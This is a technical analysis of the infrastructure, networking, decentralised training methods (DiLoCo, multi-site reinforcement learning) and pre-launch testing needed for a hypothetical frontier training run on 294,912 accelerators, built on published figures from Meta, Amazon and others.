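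The equipment at Meta's site is unevenly spread, which leaves 5 to 10 per cent of the power unusable. More than half of the main switchboards have at least 160 kW to spare, but 13 per cent have less than 50 kW, and those limit how far Meta can raise the power of every GPU in a large job. Moving GPU racks to balance the load would mean re-laying the fibre.

When a switchboard reaches 97 per cent of its limit, Meta's control software gradually lowers the power of the GPUs below it instead of shutting any down. The software takes the size of each job into account so that large pre-training jobs are affected least. Reducing power slightly on every GPU in a job slows the job less than reducing it sharply on a few.

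### Links between buildings

Meta already runs training jobs that span buildings. Techstrong IT reports that Meta combined 129,000 H100s in five data centres into one cluster within months. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, write that jobs spanning buildings have run successfully at the scale of 100,000 GPUs since the pre-training of Llama 4. Their account is stronger evidence than the single short test on 98,304 GPUs, although they do not report the jobs' goodput.

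In these jobs, tensor, context and expert groups stay within a zone, pipelines run between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic leaves a building. Latency between buildings was at most 85 microseconds in 99 per cent of measurements, compared with 40 microseconds within a building. The 150 microseconds assumed earlier was therefore too high.

For Prometheus, Meta added another layer of switches, called backend aggregation, above the networks of the individual buildings. It can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, equivalent to 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 Gb/s. The networks below can typically produce about 4.5 times as much traffic as their links to this layer can carry.

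The hypothetical run would still have enough bandwidth. If each GPU got 1/4.5 of the speed of its 800 Gb/s network card, it could send about 22 GB per second. Each GPU sends about 0.95 GB in the gradient exchange among 36 replicas, so the exchange would take 43 milliseconds.

Long cables need switches with large buffers. At 800 Gb/s, a 100 km fibre holds about 50 MB of data in transit. If the receiving switch sends a pause request, it still has to store that data and another 50 MB that the sender transmits before the request arrives. Meta therefore uses deep-buffer switches for the long links and keeps the cables to ordinary switches short.

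### Which traffic should travel furthest

Pipeline parallelism can suit the longest links better than data parallelism, for example when training a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many parameters relative to the arithmetic it does, so data parallelism has to send a large volume of gradients.

Li and colleagues compared data parallelism and pipelines between clusters, using links that could carry only a sixteenth of the full traffic. Data parallelism was 28 per cent faster for a dense model with 17 billion parameters on 64 H100s, but pipelines were 49 per cent faster for a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts on 128 H100s. In simulations of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs, the choice mattered less, and pipelines were at most 6.6 per cent slower.

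A pipeline that runs between buildings also makes each replica depend on equipment in more than one building. Salpekar and colleagues use a layout that avoids this. For a very sparse model, a planner would have to weigh faster steps against more complicated recovery.

### Synchronous training between regions

NVIDIA has already trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in one synchronous job across two data centres about 1,000 km apart. The job reached over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site, but it used only 3,072 GPUs, about 1 per cent as many as the hypothetical run.

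Google has used more chips over shorter distances. Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on training across clusters describe an early Gemini model trained synchronously in several data centres, with one replica in each group of 4,096 TPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, three of Google's sites around Council Bluffs are about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes Gemini 2.5 as trained across several nearby buildings. None of these accounts describes a frontier run split between regions hundreds of kilometres apart.

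Links between sites seem able to provide enough bandwidth for such a run. Suppose two sites each hold 18 replicas of a model with 2 trillion parameters. Each site can first sum its own gradients, then exchange 4 TB with the other. With a step every 2.7 seconds, this takes an average of 12 Tb/s in each direction, less than a thousandth of the lowest capacity Meta gives for a pair of regions. The link should be several times faster than 12 Tb/s, because the exchange can overlap with only part of the step.

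Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre. That delay hardly matters in a 2.7-second step if the sites exchange data only a few times, but it can add up to a great deal in a badly arranged job. Li and colleagues simulated data-parallel groups of 1,024 GPUs that made 62 exchanges per step. One trip round a ring of that size takes 1,023 transfers, so if every transfer waited for a link with a latency of 1 millisecond, the 62 exchanges would add more than a minute to each step.

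Meta also loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building. With RoCE's usual way of resending data, one lost packet could force the sender to resend up to 1 GB on an 800 Gb/s connection over 1,000 km.

### DiLoCo

Sites with much slower links can exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining it with the others. One round works as follows:

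1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data with AdamW, typically for hundreds of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the starting ones.
4. The sites average these differences over the network.
5. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the starting parameters.
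6. All sites load the result and begin the next round.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one. If d is the average difference, m the momentum, and μ and η two settings that the team chooses, the update is

new m = μ × old m + d

new parameters = starting parameters − η × (d + μ × new m)

With μ = 0 and η = 1, this simply averages the sites' models.

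On C4, a standard collection of web text, eight workers using DiLoCo did as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. In the two-site example, exchanging 4 TB every 500 steps instead of every step would reduce average traffic from 12 Tb/s to 24 Gb/s.

The copies may drift apart because each trains on its own data for hundreds of steps, and averaging several good models does not necessarily produce a good one. The outer settings also need tuning, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) points out that ordinary training runs don't show how to choose them.

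That paper fitted scaling laws for DiLoCo on smaller models, then tested the predictions on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. As predicted, DiLoCo reached a lower loss than data-parallel training, and it used less than a hundredth of the communication. So with the right settings, DiLoCo may not reduce model quality at these sizes.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the shared schedule, so each group of chips trains at its own pace. A small separate program combines the updates, and a failed group does not hold up the rest. Under heavy simulated failures, goodput was 88 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for data-parallel training that could drop and add workers. Models of up to 9 billion parameters matched the quality of data-parallel training, and the decoupled method compared more favourably as the models grew.

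This could remove the stalls that wasted so much of the hypothetical run's time, and it would stop the whole load from rising and falling together. But the 58 per cent depends on the failures the simulation assumed, and is weak evidence of how Meta's replicas would compare.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

Core Automation has trained a model with 32 billion parameters across sites 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25 Gb/s link. The link's bandwidth is a much tighter limit than the distance, because a 16-bit copy of the parameters takes 20 seconds to send, while light travels that far in fibre in about 70 milliseconds.

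For a model with 2 trillion parameters, sending one copy over the same link would take 21 minutes. The hypothetical run would complete 500 steps in about 22 minutes, so the link would barely keep up if the sites kept training during the transfer. If they had to wait for each transfer, they would be idle about half the time.

A model of 2 trillion parameters is about 60 times as large as Core Automation's and 200 times as large as the largest in the DiLoCo scaling study. The 72.7-billion-parameter DiLoCo run used about 1/4,800 of the compute that the hypothetical run would use in 90 days. The trend with model size is encouraging, but it covers too small a range to justify risking $2.5 billion on it.

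Li and colleagues at Meta consider only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because other methods would complicate the work of the teams that tune and debug the model. Fast links between regions seem affordable for a large company, so DiLoCo may be more useful to groups that have to rent scattered chips and ordinary network connections.

### Reinforcement learning over several sites

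Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the chips do not need to exchange gradients. One group of chips, the workers, generates answers to tasks, and another group, the trainers, uses the scored answers to update the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which the two groups run on separate machines at the same time. The workers fetch new weights over the network once the trainers have produced them, and can then pass them on to other workers.

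A distant site would therefore need to receive one copy of the weights per update and could distribute it locally. Sending 4 TB of weights at 25 Gb/s takes 21 minutes, which might be acceptable because a step of reinforcement learning can last minutes or hours. The answers need far less bandwidth. At 4 bytes per token, 100 million tokens take 0.4 GB, which the same link can send in under a second.

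The drawback is that some answers come from an older version of the model. These systems limit how old the weights may be, and Chen and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable. The alternative is wasteful, because a few very long answers can leave all the other chips idle.

According to figures that Chen and colleagues cite, generating answers takes about 80 per cent of training time on reasoning tasks. If a company divided 294,912 accelerators in the same proportion, about 236,000 would generate answers and only about 59,000 would have to train in step with one another. OpenAI has already run a job with more GPUs than that, 75,000.

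Failures also do less damage, because each group can continue while the other recovers. In an experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs with frequent artificial failures, effective training time was over 80 per cent when only the affected group restarted, compared with 60 per cent when the whole job restarted. The experiment used one small cluster, so it supports separating the two groups but does not show how well this works over long distances.

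### One run or several

Both DiLoCo and this form of reinforcement learning can use several sites to produce a single model. It seems reasonable to call the work one run if the chips keep receiving new weights that depend on one another's results. This definition includes chips that generate answers for the trainers but not chips that generated training text months earlier with an older model.

The technical difficulty of such a run depends less on its total size than on how many accelerators must finish each step together, because that number largely determines how much slow chips, stalls and limits on batch size matter. The number is 147,456 with DiLoCo on two equal sites and 59,000 in the reinforcement learning example. In either case, a company could truthfully say that it had used 294,912 accelerators to train one model, without having run a synchronous job of that size.

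## Tests before a run of unprecedented size

The largest publicly reported synchronous jobs used about 100,000 GPUs, so a team planning one on 294,912 has no proven set-up to copy. At $4 per accelerator-hour, the hypothetical run costs $28.3 million a day, or $1.2 million an hour. It therefore makes sense to begin with tests that need one server or no accelerators at all, and to use the whole cluster only for tests that need all of it.

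### Screening every server

Engineers first burn in new hardware by running the chips at full load so that weak parts fail before training starts. They then run collective tests to check that groups of GPUs exchange data correctly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a more thorough routine for newly installed servers. After stress tests of the processors and links, each server trains a small language model, and software compares the output with correct values computed in advance. The tests run again whenever a customer returns a server.

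Such tests find overheating chips, dead links and obvious arithmetic errors. They are much worse at finding grey nodes, which are servers that work correctly but slowly. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Amazon. When one GPU's network card failed, Nvidia's communication software sent that GPU's data through another GPU's card without raising an alarm. A collective test would still pass, but training steps took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Heat can cause a larger slowdown. A GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz, while one at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, and a short burn-in may end before a badly cooled chip gets that hot.

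Amazon's longer check, called a node sweep, measures the sustained speed of each GPU and of the links inside a server, then tests two servers working together. The engineers also tried groups of four and eight servers, but two were enough to reveal most network faults. A sweep takes one to two hours. Since many pairs can run at once, sweeping all 294,912 accelerators would cost about $1.2 to $2.4 million.

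On samples of 1,000 healthy and 1,000 slow servers, Amazon's system wrongly flagged 12.4 per cent of the healthy ones and missed 7.8 per cent of the slow ones. At the same error rates, one sweep of a cluster of 36,864 eight-GPU servers, 1 per cent of them slow, would flag about 4,500 healthy servers and miss 29 slow ones. A second test can clear most of the healthy servers, but the missed ones are a bigger problem because any one of them could slow down the whole run.

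A team should apply a stricter standard for servers before launch than during training. Amazon waits for the next checkpoint to replace a server that slows a running job by about 10 per cent, and restarts at once only if the slowdown reaches 20 per cent. Leaving one eight-GPU server out of the hypothetical run for 90 days would cost about $69,000, while slowing the whole run by 1 per cent would cost $25 million. If replacements are available, it is worth excluding any server that is measurably slower than the others in repeated tests.

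Amazon's cluster of thousands of GPUs averaged only 5 per cent MFU when engineers relied on burn-in and collective tests. With sweeps and continuous monitoring, it reached 17 per cent, and the average time between failures rose from 6.6 to 16.7 hours. Other teams are unlikely to see MFU triple, because even 17 per cent is low, and Lin and colleagues found that faulty machines caused little of the delay at ByteDance. But the figures show how badly a cluster can perform after passing the standard tests.

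A server can also go wrong between the sweep and the launch. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many jobs on newly introduced accelerators failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while loading data or a checkpoint. The developers of Apertus, an open language model trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, want to catch such problems with short tests on the chosen servers immediately before a job. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the job would stop if a server looked suspicious, for example because it was too hot or had a different driver. Ten minutes of these tests on 294,912 accelerators would cost about $200,000, half as much as a start that failed after 20 minutes.

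### Comparing servers on identical training

A chip that silently computes wrong numbers can pass a speed test. Meta checks suspect servers by comparing identical training runs, and this method can also screen new servers. To get the same results from all healthy hardware, Salpekar and colleagues switch off optimised attention, force other operations to use repeatable methods and disable automatic selection of the fastest method. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, because the faulty server is the one whose results differ from the rest.

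These settings also make the test less realistic, because the slower, repeatable methods may use different circuits from real training or produce less heat. Tyagi and colleagues warn that intensive training can activate hidden defects that a manufacturer's stress tests would probably miss.

Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had seven bad servers out of roughly 4,000, and each caused about one interruption every two weeks on average. If a bad server produced a detectable error only that often, a one-day test would find it about 7 per cent of the time. The real chance should be higher, since comparing checkpoints also reveals errors too small to stop a job. But at the same rate of bad servers, the hypothetical cluster would contain about 65, and a day of testing would probably miss some.

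A team could reasonably require a day without a mismatch before starting, but healthy servers can degrade during a run of several months. If every rack has spare GPUs, the team could keep testing the spares during the run and periodically swap them with active ones.

### Testing the power supply under load

Before raising the power limit on Meta's GB200s, Ardestani and colleagues ran a benchmark model and recorded power use every three seconds. They also checked the racks' own sensors against an oscilloscope and sensors on the electrical panels, and found that the racks' readings were consistently too high. Taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, instead of the maximum, gave a close match.

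A load test has to last long enough for an overload to trip the breakers. One of Meta's panels can tolerate a 10 per cent overload for 17 minutes, so a ten-minute test could miss an overload of that size. Cooling also needs more power in summer, and for short periods it used more than Meta had planned, so a site that passes in January may have less power to spare in July.

### Emulating the cluster on CPUs

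Much of the software in a training run does not use the GPUs. It loads data, schedules jobs, writes logs and tracks which replicas are healthy. Meta tested this software at a scale of 100,000 GPUs before the GPUs were available. Its tool replaces each GPU module with a CPU stand-in that usually skips the arithmetic and passes on only the dimensions of the result, and it replaces the GPU communication library with ordinary CPU communication.

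At the start of each step, Meta's replicas must agree on which of them are healthy. In the emulation, an early version of this agreement step took 9 seconds, nearly half as long as a 20-second training step. Engineers reduced it to 700 milliseconds, and the delay was later the same on the real cluster. This is good evidence that emulation can predict the speed of control software.

The hypothetical run needs faster agreement, because 700 milliseconds is only 3.5 per cent of a 20-second step but 26 per cent of the 2.7-second step estimated earlier for GB200s. Unless the agreement can overlap with training, it should take less than about 0.1 seconds. If each emulated accelerator needed one CPU core, testing the agreement with 294,912 emulated accelerators would take about 1,500 servers with 192 cores each, which would cost far less than the real cluster.

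Meta found many bugs with CPU emulation, but it misses errors in GPU code, network congestion and anything to do with heat or power.

### Injecting faults

Recovery software runs only when something breaks, so engineers have to cause faults deliberately to test it. Salpekar and colleagues tested the diagnostic tool described earlier by injecting about 1,500 faults into dozens of jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs, over several days. The tool named the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases and put it on a short list in the rest.

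All these faults made the job hang, so the test provides little evidence about how the tool handles slow GPUs or wrong gradients. A test on a few hundred GPUs also can't establish how the tool behaves on 294,912. A broader test would also break a second replica while the first is recovering, or interrupt a replica as it rejoins. Meta's software retries after timeouts and network errors but shuts down after errors that usually mean a bug or broken hardware. Engineers should inject both kinds, because misclassifying them would waste time on hopeless retries or stop healthy GPUs.

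Automatic recovery can fail many times in a row. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s that made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 sequences. A third of the sequences succeeded, compared with an eighth of manual recoveries.

The required number of tests depends on how much a failed recovery costs. With an interruption every 11 minutes, the hypothetical run would have nearly 12,000 in 90 days. If one recovery in 100 failed and forced a full restart of at least 12 minutes, the run would lose about a day. To be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate p is no higher than that, a team needs n successes in a row such that

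(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 ÷ p

For p = 0.01, that means about 300 successful recoveries. A team can collect them on small jobs running side by side, then repeat a few at full size.

### Small models and a forecast of the loss

A run can have perfect hardware and still produce a poor model. Salpekar and colleagues write that almost no company can afford to compare several full-scale runs, so developers normally tune the training recipe on small models and apply the best version to the large one. A common approach is a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained with the same recipe. Engineers fit a curve such as

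loss = L₀ + a × compute^(−b)

to the smaller models, where L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. They then check whether it predicts the largest test model before using it for the full run.

Some settings have to change with model size. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, regardless of the gradient's size. A neuron with n inputs adds up n such changes, which tend to push its output in the same direction, so the output shifts by about n times the learning rate. A layer ten times as wide therefore needs a learning rate a tenth as large to keep that shift the same.

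μP, a method that Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2022, lets a team tune settings on a small model and transfer them to a larger one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The search took 7 per cent as much computation as training the larger model. μP accounts for changes in width, but a team still has to test how the best settings change with depth, batch size and the length of the run.

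Marin, a project that develops language models in public, used runs 300 times smaller to predict its new model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts varied text. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 23 billion active parameters and a training set of 18 trillion tokens, so training it takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The team made the prediction before the result was known, and pre-training was due to end on 1 December 2026.

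Open Athena also planned to keep improving the model during the run and described the forecast as a lower bound on performance. Those improvements could raise the score above the prediction, so a better result would not prove that the forecast was accurate. A worse result would be a clear warning that the forecasting method may be flawed.

For the hypothetical run, a test 300 times smaller would take 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, three times as many as Marin's whole run. One replica of 8,192 GB200s could finish it in 11 days for about $8.5 million. The forecast has to be precise because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, in which loss falls by 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, a loss 1 per cent too high wastes about 18 per cent of the compute, or some $450 million. It would be reasonable to go on only if the ladder predicts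 its largest model's loss to within 0.5 per cent.

### Problems that small models do not show

Some instabilities appear only in larger models. If a signal grows by 10 per cent in each layer, it grows 17-fold over 30 layers but about 300-fold over 60. DeepSeek reported a related case in December 2025, in a 27-billion-parameter model with an experimental kind of connection between layers. The loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps, and signals could grow about 3,000-fold through the model's layers.

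Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, found a different problem while preparing its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 2025. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, attention scores rose above 1,000, large enough to make training unstable. Because the problem appeared in a much smaller model, the engineers could fix it before the full run. They added a step that shrinks the weights that produce the scores whenever a score exceeds 100, then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

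Engineers can expose some of these weaknesses in small models by raising the learning rate. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that doing so caused instabilities previously seen in large models. If the training recipe works only in a narrow range of learning rates, the team should fix it before moving to a bigger model.

A larger run also gives rare software bugs more chances to occur. A test on 256 GPUs for 10,000 steps gives a bug 2.56 million chances, counting one per GPU per step. The hypothetical run would exceed that number in nine steps, or about 24 seconds.

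In a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that preparation had started about two years earlier and included large trial runs. They still began the final run with known problems unresolved. During training, several apparently separate faults turned out to have one cause, a rarely triggered bug in the summation function of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks.

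### Growing in stages

A team can find many size-dependent problems by enlarging the job step by step, and these problems can appear at surprisingly small sizes. On Lablup's 63-server cluster, a storage bottleneck that was absent in tests on two to four servers appeared at 60. Training speed, presumably measured per GPU, also fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second as the job grew from 16 to 60 servers, and the slowdown lasted until engineers changed how they divided the model.

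Around the time of Llama 4, Meta went from training jobs on about 32,000 GPUs to about 100,000. If the restart time and the failure rate per GPU had stayed the same, the larger jobs would have lost 9 to 15 per cent of their time to interruptions, three times as much as the smaller ones. Meta estimated that the loss with full restarts would be 56 per cent, because both the restart time and the failure rate per GPU had increased.

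Measuring at several cluster sizes shows which quantities grow faster than the cluster. For example, the time Meta took to connect its GPUs grew faster than the number of GPUs. If that trend continued, connecting 294,912 GPUs would take about 15 minutes instead of the 10 estimated earlier. The hypothetical run could grow as follows.

| Replicas | Accelerators | Cost per day | What the stage tests for the first time |
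|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | $0.8 million | Memory, division of the model, speed per chip |
| 2 | 16,384 | $1.6 million | Gradient exchange, loss and return of a replica |
| 12 | 98,304 | $9.4 million | Several buildings, the scale of Meta's test |
| 24 | 196,608 | $18.9 million | More replicas than Meta's exchange software was designed for |
| 36 | 294,912 | $28.3 million | Power and control of the whole site |

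Each stage should deliver enough extra output to justify the added chips. Twelve replicas at 80 per cent goodput do as much work as 9.6 perfect ones. If goodput fell to 47 per cent with 36 replicas, they would do as much as about 17 perfect ones, so the 24 added replicas would contribute less than a third of their capacity. If goodput fell only to 71 per cent, the added replicas would contribute two thirds.

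Fault-tolerant replicas also let a run grow after it has started, because a new replica could join in the same way as a repaired one. The team might begin with 12 replicas and add more as the cluster becomes more reliable, which fits the finding that larger batches become useful later in training. Some of the rehearsal would then also count as useful training, though nobody appears to have reported doing this at such a scale.

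### A full-scale rehearsal

Meta's only recovery test on 98,304 GPUs was short, but it revealed the two 45-second delays described earlier. One came from the power smoother, which reacted because all the GPUs had stopped at once. A test on a few hundred GPUs would probably never have triggered that delay. With an interruption every 11 minutes, the two delays would waste 14 per cent of the hypothetical run, or about $350 million. A one-day test at full scale costs less than a tenth of that.

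The comparison somewhat overstates the rehearsal's value, because the first day of the real run would have exposed the same delays. Engineers can fix a slow recovery and continue from a checkpoint, but a mistake in the recipe may force them to discard every step trained with it. It therefore seems reasonable to start the real run with minor speed problems unsolved, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, but not with unexplained behaviour of the loss.

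A team with a fixed testing budget also has to choose between size and duration. One day on 294,912 accelerators and three days on 98,304 cost the same, and both provide about 7 million accelerator-hours. A fault that occurs once per 10 million accelerator-hours has about an even chance of appearing in either test, and would occur about 64 times in the full 90-day run. For faults of this kind, longer tests on fewer chips are just as good, and they leave the other chips free for other work.

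Problems with start-up, agreement between replicas and power swings depend on the size of the run, but they usually appear within minutes or hours. The better plan is therefore a long test at about 100,000 accelerators, followed by a one-day test at full size. With an interruption every 11 minutes, that day would include about 130 natural failures, enough to estimate the average time between failures to within about 17 per cent. Engineers should also trigger events that may not happen by chance, such as losing two replicas together, restarting everything from a checkpoint, and stopping all the chips at once.

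### How long a new cluster takes to mature

Even a careful rehearsal can come too early if the hardware is still new. At the rate of interruptions that ServerNews reported for Prometheus when it was new, a job on 294,912 GPUs would have been interrupted every 2.3 seconds. If the 99 per cent fall over the following year was steady, interruptions halved about every 55 days. At that pace, it would take about 14 months to get from the initial rate to the rate Lee and colleagues report for Muse Wonder, which is one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. A cluster that began ten times as reliable would need about eight months. Prometheus is probably a slow case, because Meta was among the first to use this kind of rack and later buyers benefit from fixes that already exist. The reported figures may also be based on different definitions of an interruption, so these estimates are rough.

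Part of the improvement comes from removing a few bad machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Amazon replaced a server outright if it needed repair three times in a week.

Firmware and software fixes take longer because they have to reach every machine. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped automatically after six days, when too many servers in one zone restarted badly. Those servers had already been stuck for hours before the update reached them, so the team changed the check to ignore machines that were unhealthy beforehand and finished nine days later. At 15 days each, only six updates would fit in 90 days if done one after another. Making the important ones before a long run is safer and also avoids mixing versions in one job.

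A company can use an immature cluster for scaling ladders, small experiments and the shorter stages of growth while reliability improves. Prometheus, for example, kept getting more reliable after the Muse Wonder runs. But a team shouldn't plan to use all 294,912 accelerators for one run in the month they arrive.

### Go or no-go

The thresholds below are estimates for the hypothetical run.

| Area | Go if | Otherwise |
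|---|---|---|
| Servers | Every server passes two sweeps and a day of identical training | Replace or retest the exceptions |
| Power | The site holds full load for over 20 minutes, and a sudden stop stays within the utility's limits | Lower the power limit or add smoothing |
| Control software | Emulation of all 294,912 accelerators adds less than 0.1 seconds per step | Fix it on CPUs before using the cluster |
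| Recovery | 300 recoveries in a row succeed for each common fault | Keep testing on small jobs |
| Recipe | The ladder predicts its largest model's loss to within 0.5 per cent | Do not start, at any size |
| Reliability | A job on about 100,000 accelerators averages 47,000 accelerator-hours between interruptions for a week | Run smaller jobs while the cluster matures |
| Full size | One day gives at least 70 per cent goodput, with speed per chip within 5 per cent of a single replica's | Start with 12 replicas and add more later |
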